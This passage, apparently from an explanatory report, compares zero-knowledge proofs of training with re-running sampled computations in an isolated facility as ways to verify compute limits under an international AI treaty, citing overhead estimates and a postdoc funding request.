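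Earlier assessments were much less optimistic. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues reported in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the run itself. They also expected that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture.

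Peigné and colleagues accept these assessments for existing systems but say their design lowers the overhead by about five orders of magnitude. The secret training specification answers the objection about the architecture, but the lower overhead comes from checking less, not from faster proofs. A GPU running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 2 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second during training, but in the proposed system it could prove only about 11,000 per second. Proving every operation would take about 18 billion times as much compute as training, compared with 500,000 times in the earlier estimate.

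The sceptics' figure is for proving the entire computation, and the overhead of a few percent is for proving only a sample, so both can be correct.

Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding request from one of the paper's co-authors, says that if the follow-up research fails, the most likely reason is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable. The request is for about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months of mostly theoretical work, while others build prototypes.

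Smaller demonstrations could come much sooner. Xia and colleagues consider fine-tuning with small adapters the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed. Such a demonstration would test the cryptography, but not deterministic training of a full model across thousands of GPUs.

#### Re-running in a sealed room

For a treaty between rival states, Cankaya prefers re-running the sampled computations inside the developer's facility, on isolated computers that each side supplies and that check each other's results. Only an agreed minimum of information leaves the room where the computers are kept. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup, in case they mature enough to be the better choice.

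Cankaya wants a system that can be installed within weeks or months using existing technology, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs at frontier scale don't meet that schedule. The alternative, re-running training steps, requires both sides to trust that the room where this happens is isolated, because the computers inside it handle the secret weights and data.

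Both approaches share some difficulties. Cankaya also relies on network taps, and warns that training requires either taps for extremely fast connections or a monitored area as large as the entire cluster. In this threat model, neither side trusts a chip made by the other, even after inspecting it, so verification cannot rely on the trainer's network cards alone. Cankaya also thinks checking total training compute is not enough to prevent secret AI development, so a working compute limit would meet only part of what such a treaty needs.

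Both designs sample from committed records, so states could install the taps and start by re-running the sampled computations, then switch to zero-knowledge proofs if the proofs become practical.
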